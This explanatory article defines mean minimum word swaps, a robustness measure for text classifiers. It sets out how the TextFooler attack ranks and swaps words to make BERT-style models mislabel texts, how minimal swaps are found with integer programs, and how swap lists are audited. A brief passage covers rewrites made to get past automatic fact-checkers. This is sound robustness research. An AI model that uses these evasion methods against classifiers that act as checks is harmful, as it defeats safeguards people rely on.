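# Mean minimum word swaps as a measure of adversarial robustness in text classifiers

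## Word-swap attacks and the scores used to report them

Mean minimum word swaps (MMWS) measures how well a text classifier withstands small, deliberate changes of wording. It is the smallest number of words that an attacker must replace in a text to make the classifier mislabel it, averaged over a set of test texts. A higher value means a more robust classifier. Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2022) named the measure in *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization*. They wanted it because the usual score, the share of texts that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack, was zero for all three classifiers they trained on IMDb film reviews. They also wanted to avoid the usual remedy, a limit on the number of replacements, because it needs careful resetting for each dataset.

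### Classifiers, word swaps and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sports, business or science for a news item. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. They usually also return a score for each possible label, which researchers interpret as the classifier's confidence. Each text in a test set has a true label, and the classifier is correct when its label matches.

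*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an open-source toolkit of the same name, gives a five-word film review as its opening example, "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, labelled the review positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" made the same classifier label it negative with 100% confidence, although few readers would take the new version for a complaint.

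That change was one word swap, which means replacing one word in a text with a permitted alternative (not exchanging the positions of two words). The permitted alternatives for a word in a given text form its candidate list, so "spotless" must have been on the list for "perfect". The altered review is an adversarial example, which is a text that the classifier labels wrongly after permitted swaps that are meant to preserve its true label.

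Swapping a word does not in itself preserve a text's meaning. In a TextAttack tutorial, for example, the only candidate replacement for every word is "banana", and the resulting attack makes a BERT news classifier mislabel eight of ten news items. Any guarantee that a human would still give the altered text its original label has to come from the candidate lists and from any further checks on the result.

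### How TextFooler searches

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) offered TextFooler, the program that found "spotless", as a simple baseline attack. It is still in use, for example in *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark from October 2026. TextFooler treats the classifier as a black box. It submits texts and reads the labels and confidence scores that come back, with no access to the network's weights or training data.

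TextFooler first ranks the words by their influence on the prediction. It deletes one word at a time, sends the shortened text to the classifier, and records how far the confidence in the correct label drops. For the five-word review, it queries the classifier with "performance by the actor", then "Perfect by the actor", and so on. The bigger the drop, the higher the word ranks. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the gain in confidence for the new label, which moves the word further up. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar. In the example, that would leave "perfect", "performance" and "actor".

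In the second step TextFooler replaces words, starting from the top of the ranking. For each word it takes up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech, and tries the rest in the text one by one. It discards any version that a sentence-comparison model scores as too far in meaning from the text it started with. What happens next depends on the classifier's answers:

- If at least one candidate produces a wrong label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original in meaning, and stops.
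- If none does, it picks the candidate that lowers the confidence in the correct label the most, leaves that swap in place, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.
- If no candidate lowers the confidence at all, the word stays as it was.

The attack fails if the ranking runs out before the label changes.

The short review needed only one swap, while another published example needed three. That example describes characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality", and a recurrent network correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler changed the label to positive by replacing "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

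Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues removed it and picked words at random, while holding the share of changed words constant, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews after the attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. A few well-chosen swaps therefore lower accuracy far more than the same number of random ones, which is why we can learn anything about a classifier by counting swaps.

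It is less clear how often altered texts keep their true label. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the two sets of labels agreed in 92% of cases. *DecisionRobust* reports a less favourable result. In one of its comparisons, TextFooler has a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typing errors, but a substantially lower one when only label-preserving successes count.

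TextFooler never undoes a swap and doesn't check whether fewer would have been enough. The number of swaps in a successful attack may therefore be larger than the minimum needed.

### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Some texts in a test set need no attack because the classifier already mislabels them. On each of the others, the attack either flips the classifier's label or fails. Three scores summarise the results, and TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run on 200 film reviews that shows how they differ. The run used DeepWordBug, which isn't a word-swap attack, but the counting is the same for word swaps. The classifier, a recurrent network, mislabelled 43 of the 200 reviews before any attack. Of the other 157, the attack flipped 128 and failed on 29.

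| Score | What it counts | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | unaltered texts labelled correctly, out of all test texts | 157 of 200, or 78.5% |
| Attack success rate | texts flipped, out of those labelled correctly at the start | 128 of 157, or 81.5% |
| Accuracy under attack (AUA) | texts still labelled correctly after the attack, out of all test texts | 29 of 200, or 14.5% |

Attack success rate and AUA have different denominators, but either can be calculated from the other if clean accuracy is known. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) computes the success rate as the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. Here, 64 points divided by 78.5 again gives 81.5%. *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on defending classifiers against word-level attacks, treats AUA as the more important of the two.

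Published AUA figures are not always comparable because their denominators differ. Tomonari and colleagues define AUA over the whole test set, as TextAttack does, but Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, compute it over 1,000 texts that the classifier had already got right. By that rule, the run above would have an AUA of 18.5% (29 of 157) instead of the 14.5% in the table. In the *S-GBT* results, one classifier of IMDb film reviews has a clean accuracy of 79.4% and an AUA of 92.3%, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same texts.

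AUA also depends on how many swaps the attacker may make. Most attack programs set no limit, according to *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), and some will change every word in a sentence if necessary. A budget is the largest number of swaps an attacker may make in one text. AUA with a budget is the share of texts that the classifier still labels correctly when the attack stays within that limit, and AUA without a budget is the share it still labels correctly when swaps are unlimited.

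The budget has no agreed value. An example command in the appendix to *TextAttack* allows two swaps. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) allows 20 in its own attack. Li and colleagues instead set the budget as a share of the text's words, 10% for IMDb reviews and 30% for news items from AG News, because the reviews are much longer (208 words on average, against 44). For a text of average length, that is about 21 swaps in IMDb and 13 in AG News.

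A failed attack shows only that one search, which takes shortcuts, found no swaps that make the classifier mislabel the text. Tomonari and colleagues define AUA more strictly, counting a text only if the classifier correctly labels every version that the permitted swaps can produce. If TextFooler uses the same candidate lists, the AUA measured with it can be higher than this strict value but never lower, because any text it flips also fails the strict test.

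### Why these scores are pass/fail

In every version of AUA, each text counts as a one or a zero. Bouri and colleagues define it as an average of indicator values, with one for each text whose label stayed the same and zero for each text whose label changed. The attack success rate has the same structure with the ones and zeros reversed. Neither formula includes the number of swaps.

Each successful attack adds one to the count of broken texts, however many swaps it needed. In the "banana" run, a news item about a police unit for card fraud was misclassified after one swap, and another, about pensions at the firm Turner & Newall, after six.

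A swap budget recovers some of the lost detail, but it only separates texts whose label changes within the budget from those whose label doesn't. With a budget of five, the attack succeeds on one of those two news items and fails on the other. A text whose label changes after one swap still scores the same as one that takes five, and a text that takes six scores the same as one whose label never changes.

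AUA is least able to distinguish classifiers when attacks succeed on nearly every text, which is common for long texts. In the TextFooler paper, a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDb fell from 89.2% to 0.0%, and a recurrent network's fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. Their AUA scores are nearly identical, but TextFooler changed an average of 3.5% of the words for the first and 5.1% for the second. The problem persists in the 2026 results of Bouri and colleagues, where IMDb classifiers without any special defence score between 0.2% and 2.6% against three different attacks.

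Because the amount of change matters, many researchers separately report the average percentage of words that the attack replaced. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* treats a higher percentage as a sign of a more robust classifier, on the grounds that the attack had to do more. This seems reasonable when the attack stays the same, but not when comparing different attacks. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) describe a search program called GAversary. In its best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. GAversary also changed just under twice as many words as the attacks it was compared with. Judged by the percentage alone, the same classifiers would look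 nearly twice as robust against GAversary, even though it reduced their accuracy more.

Part of that difference may be real, since a stronger attack also breaks harder texts, which may need more swaps. But part of it may come from unnecessary swaps, and readers can't separate the two using the percentage. A count of swaps describes the classifier only if it doesn't depend on how efficiently a particular attack used them.

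### The minimum swap count and MMWS

The minimum swap count of a text is the fewest permitted swaps that make the classifier mislabel it. The classifier and the candidate lists determine this number for each text, even if no attack finds it.

Tomonari and colleagues use a four-word review, "this movie is good", that is short enough to check by hand. The candidate list for "movie" contains "film", the list for "good" contains "nice" and "great", and the other two words have no alternatives. With two choices for one word and three for the other, there are six versions of the review. These are the original, three versions with one swap, and two with two swaps ("this film is nice" and "this film is great"). Suppose the classifier correctly labels the original positive. If it labels any of the one-swap versions negative, the minimum swap count is 1. If it labels all three positive but labels a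 two-swap version negative, the count is 2.

In a real example from the same paper, an attack used three times the minimum number of swaps. The review called a film an "occasionally funny but overall limp fish-out-of-water story", and the classifier correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler used three swaps to make the label positive: "intermittently" for "occasionally", "general" for "overall" and "history" for "story". A search for the minimum found that swapping "funny" for "hilarious" was enough.

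MMWS is the average of the minimum swap counts over the test set. For a test set of *n* texts, where text $x_i$ has the true label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{MMWS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min\bigl\{\,d(x',x_i)\;:\;x'\in G(x_i),\;\; f(x')\neq y_i\,\bigr\}$$

Here $G(x_i)$ is the set of all versions of the text $x_i$ that the permitted swaps can produce, including the original; $d(x',x_i)$ is the number of swapped words in a version $x'$; and $f(x')$ is the label that the classifier gives it. The braces contain the swap counts of all the versions that the classifier mislabels. The formula takes the smallest count for each text and averages these over all the texts. A text that the classifier mislabels without any swaps contributes zero, and a text has no finite count if no combination of permitted swaps makes the classifier mislabel it.

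A hypothetical example shows what the average adds. Classifiers A and B are given the same five texts with the same candidate lists, and both label all five correctly before any swaps.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | MMWS | AUA, no budget | AUA, budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

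(The columns for the five texts hold minimum swap counts, and the AUA figures assume an attacker who always finds the minimum.)

Without a budget, every text eventually breaks and both classifiers score zero, even though the easiest text to break for B takes more swaps than the hardest one for A. With a budget of two swaps, A scores zero and B scores 100%, because all of A's texts break within two swaps and none of B's do. B's score falls to 60% at a budget of four, since texts 1 and 5 now break, and to zero at seven, where the classifiers tie again. The comparison therefore depends on the budget the analyst chooses. MMWS does not require a budget, and it shows that an attacker needs an average of 1.4 swaps per text against A and 5 against B.

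The comparison is only as reliable as the ten counts in the table. If TextFooler had produced them, any of them could be too high, and the size of the error could differ between A and B. The counts also apply only to one set of candidate lists. Adding one alternative for one word could reduce a count from 7 to 1.

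## Choosing which word swaps to allow

A minimum swap count depends on the candidate lists as much as on the classifier. If the lists are empty, a correctly labelled text has no finite count. If any word may replace any other, an attacker can replace "good" with "bad", and the count is 1 for a reason unrelated to robustness. The analyst has to choose useful lists between these extremes.

Adding candidates can lower a minimum but never raise it. Suppose an analyst extends a set of lists $L$ to a longer set $L'$. Every version of a text that $L$ could produce is still available, so the search covers all the old versions and some new ones:

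$$G_L(x)\subseteq G_{L'}(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{L'}(x)\le m_L(x)$$

Here $G_L(x)$ is the set of versions of text $x$ under the lists $L$, and $m_L(x)$ is the minimum swap count. The same holds for MMWS. (It need not hold for the counts that TextFooler reports, because with more words to choose from, its search can take a worse route and use more swaps.)

If neither set of lists contains the other, the inequality doesn't apply, and a score of 5 from one laboratory isn't comparable with a 7 from another. Changing the lists can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a text takes two swaps against classifier A and three against classifier B. Adding a candidate word that changes B's prediction in a single swap, but not A's, would lower B's count to one and leave A's at two.

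Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than that of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, but TextFooler also accepted replacement words that were less similar to the originals. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both search methods under TextFooler's limits on short film reviews. GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of them and TextFooler's on 91.1%. They concluded that TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser limits, not from a better search.

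### The rule in the 2022 paper

Tomonari and colleagues admit a candidate if it passes three tests:

- Its GloVe vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the original word. GloVe represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two such vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
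- The text with the swap has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original text, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector.
- The candidate is the same part of speech as the original word.

In one published example, the smallest attack on the positive review "it's a charming and often affecting journey" makes three swaps, producing "it's a ravishing and normally influenced journey". Few readers would accept "influenced" as a synonym for "affecting" here, and the result is poor English, but the list allowed the swap, so the text still counts as a 3 in the average. Without "influenced" on the list, the count could have stayed at 3 or gone up, or no combination of allowed swaps might have changed the classifier's label.

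The rule also tests each swap with every other word unchanged. Tomonari and colleagues explain that accounting for altered neighbouring words is difficult. The integer program that finds their minima can therefore combine any swaps that passed separately. Suppose two swaps each leave the text with a similarity of 0.88 but together lower it to 0.76. The combination fails the 0.8 condition but still counts as a permitted version of the text.

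This flaw can't affect a text with a minimum swap count of 1, because testing the single swap also tests the whole altered text. It matters more as counts rise, and so more for long reviews than for single sentences. The flaw can only make counts too low, since enforcing the sentence condition on the finished text would remove some allowed versions and add none. An analyst can enforce the condition by testing the finished text, forbidding the combination of swaps if it fails, and searching again.

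### What earlier attacks let through

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues studied the output of two attacks that were said to preserve meaning and grammar. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDb reviews, Yelp business reviews and brief film reviews from the MR dataset, and GeneticAttack against a recurrent network on IMDb. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset. According to the paper's appendix, ten crowd workers judged each of 100 randomly chosen successful attacks for each pairing of attack and dataset.

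The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers chose this wording because people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They set 4, "agree", as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

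LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by GeneticAttack, or 38% overall. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "don't really want to knew".

Some swaps even changed the review's verdict. One negative review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's label changed to positive. A reader might well also call the new text positive, so BERT may have made no mistake. In an MMWS calculation, this review would still count as a 1, the lowest score a correctly labelled text can get.

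Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, using human judgments to set its similarity limits. Workers first judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on their answers, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated altered texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 from each. The lowest level at which workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved was 0.98. The researchers also added LanguageTool to reject swaps that introduce errors.

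| TextFooler against BERT | IMDb | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict, but no word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Strict, but no sentence-similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
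| Strict, but no grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

Attack success fell by at least 71 points on every dataset. The last three rows show that the word-similarity limit caused most of the drop and the grammar check very little. Anyone calculating MMWS may therefore find that strict swap lists leave many texts unflippable, although a failed TextFooler attack doesn't prove that a text can't be flipped.

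The figures of 0.9 and 0.98 don't transfer directly to the 2022 rule. Morris and colleagues measured sentence similarity with a different encoder, and they used word vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. Tomonari and colleagues name GloVe but don't mention counter-fitting. Without it, opposites such as "good" and "bad" can have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences.

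### Why similarity scores miss bad swaps

Raising the thresholds helps, but it can't separate good candidates from bad ones if the similarity scores don't distinguish them. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined this on AG News items, using as its standard WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" matches the sense of "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense of the word.

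Even an attack that took its candidates from WordNet mostly chose synonyms in the wrong sense. Of the 26,600 words it replaced, it swapped 20.2% for a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% for a synonym in some other sense. Lists built from word vectors contained even fewer synonyms. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in counter-fitted GloVe, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. This is a strict standard, since a swap that WordNet doesn't list can still leave a news item on the same topic. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the remaining words.

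They then tested whether the usual filters remove the bad candidates:

- Word similarity separated right-sense synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but separated them poorly from wrong-sense synonyms. Other forms of the same word tended to score higher than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours swaps such as "recommend" to "recommends", which usually break the grammar.
- Sentence similarity hardly reacted to the kind of swap. Replacing words with their opposites gave about the same scores as replacing them with synonyms. After as many as ten swaps for random common words, the average similarity was still roughly 0.80 or higher.
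- LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee deliberately spoiled an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 sentences, and the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

The sentence-similarity result matters for the 2022 rule because that rule uses the same encoder, with a threshold of 0.8. If ten random word swaps barely bring an item of about 40 words down to that level, one swap in an IMDb review of 159 words is very unlikely to do so. Chiang and Lee compared short windows around each swap and found that whole texts score even higher. In long reviews, the sentence test probably rejects almost nothing, so nearly all the filtering comes from the word-similarity and part-of-speech tests.

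Such gaps do more harm in a search for the minimum number of swaps, because a candidate that reverses the meaning of a review is often the quickest way to flip the label. One bad candidate among hundreds can therefore determine the count for the whole text.

### How people rated the minimal examples

Tomonari and colleagues expected that fewer swaps would do less damage to a text, and they asked nine native English speakers living in the United States and the United Kingdom to check. The raters saw adversarial examples made from IMDb reviews, some by TextFooler and some by the search for the minimum, with the same candidate lists behind both. Three people scored each example for grammar and for meaning on these scales, paraphrased here:

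| Score | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | correct | a paraphrase with the same content; the label stays the same |
| 3 | incorrect, but acceptable in casual use | the content has changed a little; the label stays the same |
| 2 | one or two clear errors | the meaning has changed more; the label is thought to stay the same |
| 1 | three or more clear errors | the meaning has changed more, and the label may change |

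For the baseline model, which had no adversarial training, the average grammar score was 2.18 for TextFooler's examples and 2.51 for the minimal ones. The average meaning score rose from 2.16 to 2.37. Both scores also rose for the two adversarially trained models, and the best results for any model were 2.80 for grammar and 2.52 for meaning. Since the swaps came from the same lists, the improvement must come from making fewer or different swaps, and ratings did fall as the number of swaps increased.

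The absolute level is less reassuring. The average meaning score of 2.37 lies between two ratings that both mean the label survives, but the average can still include 1s, the only rating that means the label may have changed. There would be no 1s if every rating were a 2 or a 3. But the average would also be 2.37 if 20% of the ratings were 1s, 35% were 2s, 33% were 3s and 12% were 4s, and then one rating in five would put the label in doubt. At most, about 54% of the ratings could be 1s, with 4s for all the rest. Tomonari and colleagues report averages and not the share of 1s, so their results don't show how many of the minimal examples are true adversarial examples.

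The unaltered reviews have no grammar scores for comparison. Amateur film reviews contain errors of their own, so some of the gap between 2.51 and 4 may have existed before any words were swapped.

### Checking the label directly

A word swap can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Swapping "journey" for "trip", for example, slightly alters the content of a review but not its verdict. Swapping "hardly" for "just" is also a small edit, but it may reverse the verdict. This is partly why Jin and colleagues found high agreement on labels, while Morris and colleagues found that raters were on average unsure whether the same attack preserved meaning. MMWS depends on the label, so the most direct check is to have someone label the altered text without seeing the original.

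Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, tested five word-swap attacks on BERT by having ten volunteers label 50 altered reviews per attack from each of two datasets. On MR, where reviews average 20 words, the volunteers gave the true label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of the texts, depending on the attack. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. On IMDb, they gave the true label to between 86.9% and 90.6% of the texts for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth. IMDb's longer reviews probably hold up better because readers can still tell the critic's opinion from the unchanged sentences.

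Guo and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. It labelled 91.5% of the unaltered MR reviews correctly but only 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered ones, so most of its errors on the altered reviews came from the attacks rather than the difficulty of the task. GPT-4o's percentages were within about five points of the volunteers' for every attack on both datasets. However, the texts GPT-4o judged and those the volunteers judged came from attacks with different query limits, and similar averages don't show that a model and a person agree on any particular text.

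Other results suggest caution about replacing human judges with models. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants on texts that language models had edited to change the true label. Word-swap attacks are meant to preserve the true label, but in both cases the judge has to decide what the label is after the edit. The models that came closest to the human answers were unrelated to the model that made the edits and had no extra training on the dataset. Classifiers with such training labelled ordinary texts best but were often poor judges of edited ones. Even the best judges differed from the human results by an average of 22.78 points. The human answers were also an imperfect standard, because agreement between annotators was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

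How the judge reaches its verdict also matters. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied false claims that language models had rewritten to get past automatic fact-checkers. Free rewrites like these can drift much further than word swaps. In the worst case, 78.4% of the rewrites fooled the checker, but only 0.27% both fooled it and still made the original false claim. On another set of rewrites, a sentence-similarity filter lowered the success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%, although the rate counting only valid rewrites was 2.13%. Cen and colleagues got their best results by splitting each claim into separate facts and checking that each one survived. When they instead judged each rewrite as a whole, about 40% of the rewrites that passed were invalid according to two expert annotators.

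### Building, freezing and auditing a list

These findings suggest an order of work for anyone who intends to publish an MMWS figure.

1. Take candidates from a named source and record its version. If the source distinguishes word senses, keep only the synonyms for the sense that the word has in the text, as Chiang and Lee recommend.
2. Set the similarity thresholds by asking people, as Morris and colleagues did, and use the same word vectors and sentence encoder as in the final list. A threshold from another paper means little with a different encoder.
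3. Read the list before using it. There may be too many entries to check in every context, but the distinct word pairs are fewer, and the riskiest are easy to find: words of praise and blame, negations, and qualifiers such as "hardly". Put doubtful pairs back into their texts and ask which label the result deserves.
4. Freeze the list before attacking any classifier. Save the permitted alternatives for every position in every text as a file, publish it, and use it unchanged for every classifier and every attack in the comparison. Report how many alternatives a word has on average and how many words have none.
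5. Find the minimal adversarial examples, then draw a random sample from every classifier's results and mix in unaltered texts. Have at least three people label each text without knowing which kind it is. *TextCloak* (2026), a paper on altering texts so that others can't use them to train language models, offers a template: three human raters and three language models score each text, with the method hidden and the order of versions random. Report the share of altered texts that keep their true label next to the same figure for the unaltered ones. With 200 altered texts and a result of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.
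6. Use language models to screen the examples that people didn't see. Choose models that are unrelated to the classifiers under test and have no extra training on the dataset, and first measure how often they agree with the human raters, text by text, on the audited sample.
7. If too many labels have changed, remove the entries responsible, give the list a new version number and recompute the minimum for every text and every classifier. Look for bad entries in all the classifiers' examples together. Removing only those that one classifier's examples exposed can raise that classifier's score while leaving equally bad entries in place against the others.

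## Finding the exact minimum with an integer program

If an attack flips a label with five swaps, the minimum is at most five. Proving that it is exactly five requires ruling out every version of the text with four or fewer swaps, and the number of versions grows rapidly with the number of swaps. If a review has 60 replaceable words with three candidates each, checking versions one at a time would take about 40 million checks to prove a minimum of five and about 38 billion to prove a minimum of seven.

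Tomonari and colleagues instead express the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists, often after examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

The approach comes from image recognition. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes a classifier mislabel it, and called the average over a test set the mean minimum adversarial distortion. MMWS is the same idea with word swaps in place of pixel changes. Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021), in *Verification of text classification model using mathematical optimization solver*, first treated a word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, like pixels and allowed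 small changes to those numbers. But a point close to the vector for "good" usually isn't the vector of any word, so the 2022 program allows only the vectors of permitted words.

### Turning swaps into variables

For each position $i$ in the text, number the original word 0 and its candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on. The variable $b_{ij}$ is 1 if the altered text has word $j$ at position $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $v_{ij}$ be the vector for that word, and let $f$ be the network, which gives one score per label. For a classifier with two labels, the program is:

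$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge 1} b_{ij}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{j\ge 0} b_{ij}=1 \quad\text{for every position } i\\
& v'_i=\sum_{j\ge 0} b_{ij}\,v_{ij} \quad\text{for every position } i\\
& f_{\text{true}}(v') < f_{\text{wrong}}(v')\\
& b_{ij}\in\{0,1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum to minimise leaves out $j=0$, the original word, so it equals the number of words replaced. The first constraint puts exactly one word in each position. The second picks out that word's vector, because every other term in the sum is multiplied by zero. The inequality requires the wrong label to score higher than the true one.

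For the review "this movie is good" and the candidate lists given earlier, the program becomes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & b_{\text{film}}+b_{\text{nice}}+b_{\text{great}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & b_{\text{this}}=1,\qquad b_{\text{is}}=1\\
& b_{\text{movie}}+b_{\text{film}}=1\\
& b_{\text{good}}+b_{\text{nice}}+b_{\text{great}}=1\\
& v'_1=b_{\text{this}}v_{\text{this}},\qquad v'_3=b_{\text{is}}v_{\text{is}}\\
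& v'_2=b_{\text{movie}}v_{\text{movie}}+b_{\text{film}}v_{\text{film}}\\
& v'_4=b_{\text{good}}v_{\text{good}}+b_{\text{nice}}v_{\text{nice}}+b_{\text{great}}v_{\text{great}}\\
& (y_{\text{positive}},\,y_{\text{negative}})=f(v'_1,v'_2,v'_3,v'_4)\\
& y_{\text{positive}}<y_{\text{negative}}
\end{aligned}
$$

All seven $b$ variables must be 0 or 1. Setting $b_{\text{film}}$ and $b_{\text{great}}$ to 1 produces "this film is great" with two swaps. The solver may accept that version only if the network scores it as negative.

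The same program covers the two special cases. If the classifier already mislabels the original text, keeping every word satisfies all the constraints, and the minimum is 0 swaps. If no combination of swaps makes the classifier mislabel the text, the solver determines that the program has no solution, which proves that the text is unflippable.

Solvers handle "at most" but not "strictly less than", so the analyst has to require the wrong label to lead by a tiny amount, such as 0.000001. With more than two labels, the true label only has to lose to one of the others. The analyst can solve one program for each wrong label and keep the smallest answer, or follow Tomonari and colleagues and write the highest wrong-label score as a maximum, which takes one extra binary variable per wrong label.

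### Encoding a ReLU unit

The constraints above still contain the network $f$, which must also be written as linear equations and inequalities. Most of it already has this form, because a linear equation gives each output of an affine layer as a sum of the inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, plus a constant. The ReLU units between these layers are harder to convert. A ReLU unit takes a number $x$ and returns $y=\max(x,0)$, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

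Tjeng and colleagues encode each unit with one binary variable $a$, which is 1 when the unit passes its input through and 0 when it returns zero. They also need a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input, with $l\le x\le u$ for every permitted version of the text. Four inequalities then do the work:

| Inequality | When $a=1$ | When $a=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y\ge x$ | with the next inequality, forces $y=x$ | rules out a positive $x$, since $y=0$ |
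| $y\le x-l(1-a)$ | becomes $y\le x$ | becomes $y\le x-l$, which never restricts $y=0$ because $x\ge l$ |
| $y\ge 0$ | rules out a negative $x$, since $y=x$ | with the next inequality, forces $y=0$ |
| $y\le u\,a$ | becomes $y\le u$, which never restricts $y=x$ because $x\le u$ | becomes $y\le 0$ |

Suppose $l=-3$ and $u=5$, and the chosen words give $x=2$. With $a=0$, the inequalities require $y$ to be at least 2 and at most 0, which is impossible, so the solver must set $a=1$, which gives $y=2$. If the words give $x=-1$ instead, $a=1$ would require $y$ to be at least 0 and at most −1, so the solver must set $a=0$, which gives $y=0$. When $x=0$, both values of $a$ give $y=0$.

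A unit needs the binary variable only if it is unstable, meaning $l<0<u$. If $l\ge 0$, the input is never negative, so $\max(x,0)=x$ and the equation $y=x$ replaces all four inequalities. If $u\le 0$, the input is never positive, and $y=0$ replaces them. Tjeng and colleagues call units in either case stable.

### Finding the bounds

In the network that Tomonari and colleagues tested, a hidden unit's input is a constant plus one contribution from each word, so the bounds are easy to compute. The lower bound $l$ comes from adding up the smallest contribution that any permitted word can make at each position, and the upper bound $u$ comes from adding up the largest.

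As an invented example, suppose that in "this movie is good" the constant and the two fixed words together contribute −1 to a unit. "Movie" contributes 0.5 and its substitute "film" 0.2, while "good" contributes 2 and its substitutes "nice" and "great" contribute 1.5 and −0.5. Then $l=-1+0.2-0.5=-1.3$ and $u=-1+0.5+2=1.5$, so the unit is unstable. If the fixed part were 1 instead of −1, $l$ would be 0.7 and the unit would need no binary variable.

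These bounds are exact for the first hidden layer because the choice of word at one position doesn't restrict the choice at another. In deeper layers, the inputs to a unit depend on the same words and can't all reach their extremes together, so adding up the extremes gives bounds that are too wide. Wide bounds slow the solver down but leave the answer correct. Bounds that are too narrow would exclude permitted versions of the text and could make the computed minimum too large.

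The slowdown comes from how solvers work. A solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, as if a text could be 60% "movie" and 40% "film". This relaxed problem is much easier, and because it still includes every real version of the text, its answer can't be higher than the true minimum. If the relaxed answer is 1.3, the minimum must be at least 2, since the number of swaps is a whole number. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, such as $b_{\text{film}}$, and solves two smaller problems, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It keeps splitting and discards any branch whose relaxed answer shows that it can't contain a text with fewer swaps than the best real text found so far. When no branches are left, that best text has the minimum number of swaps.

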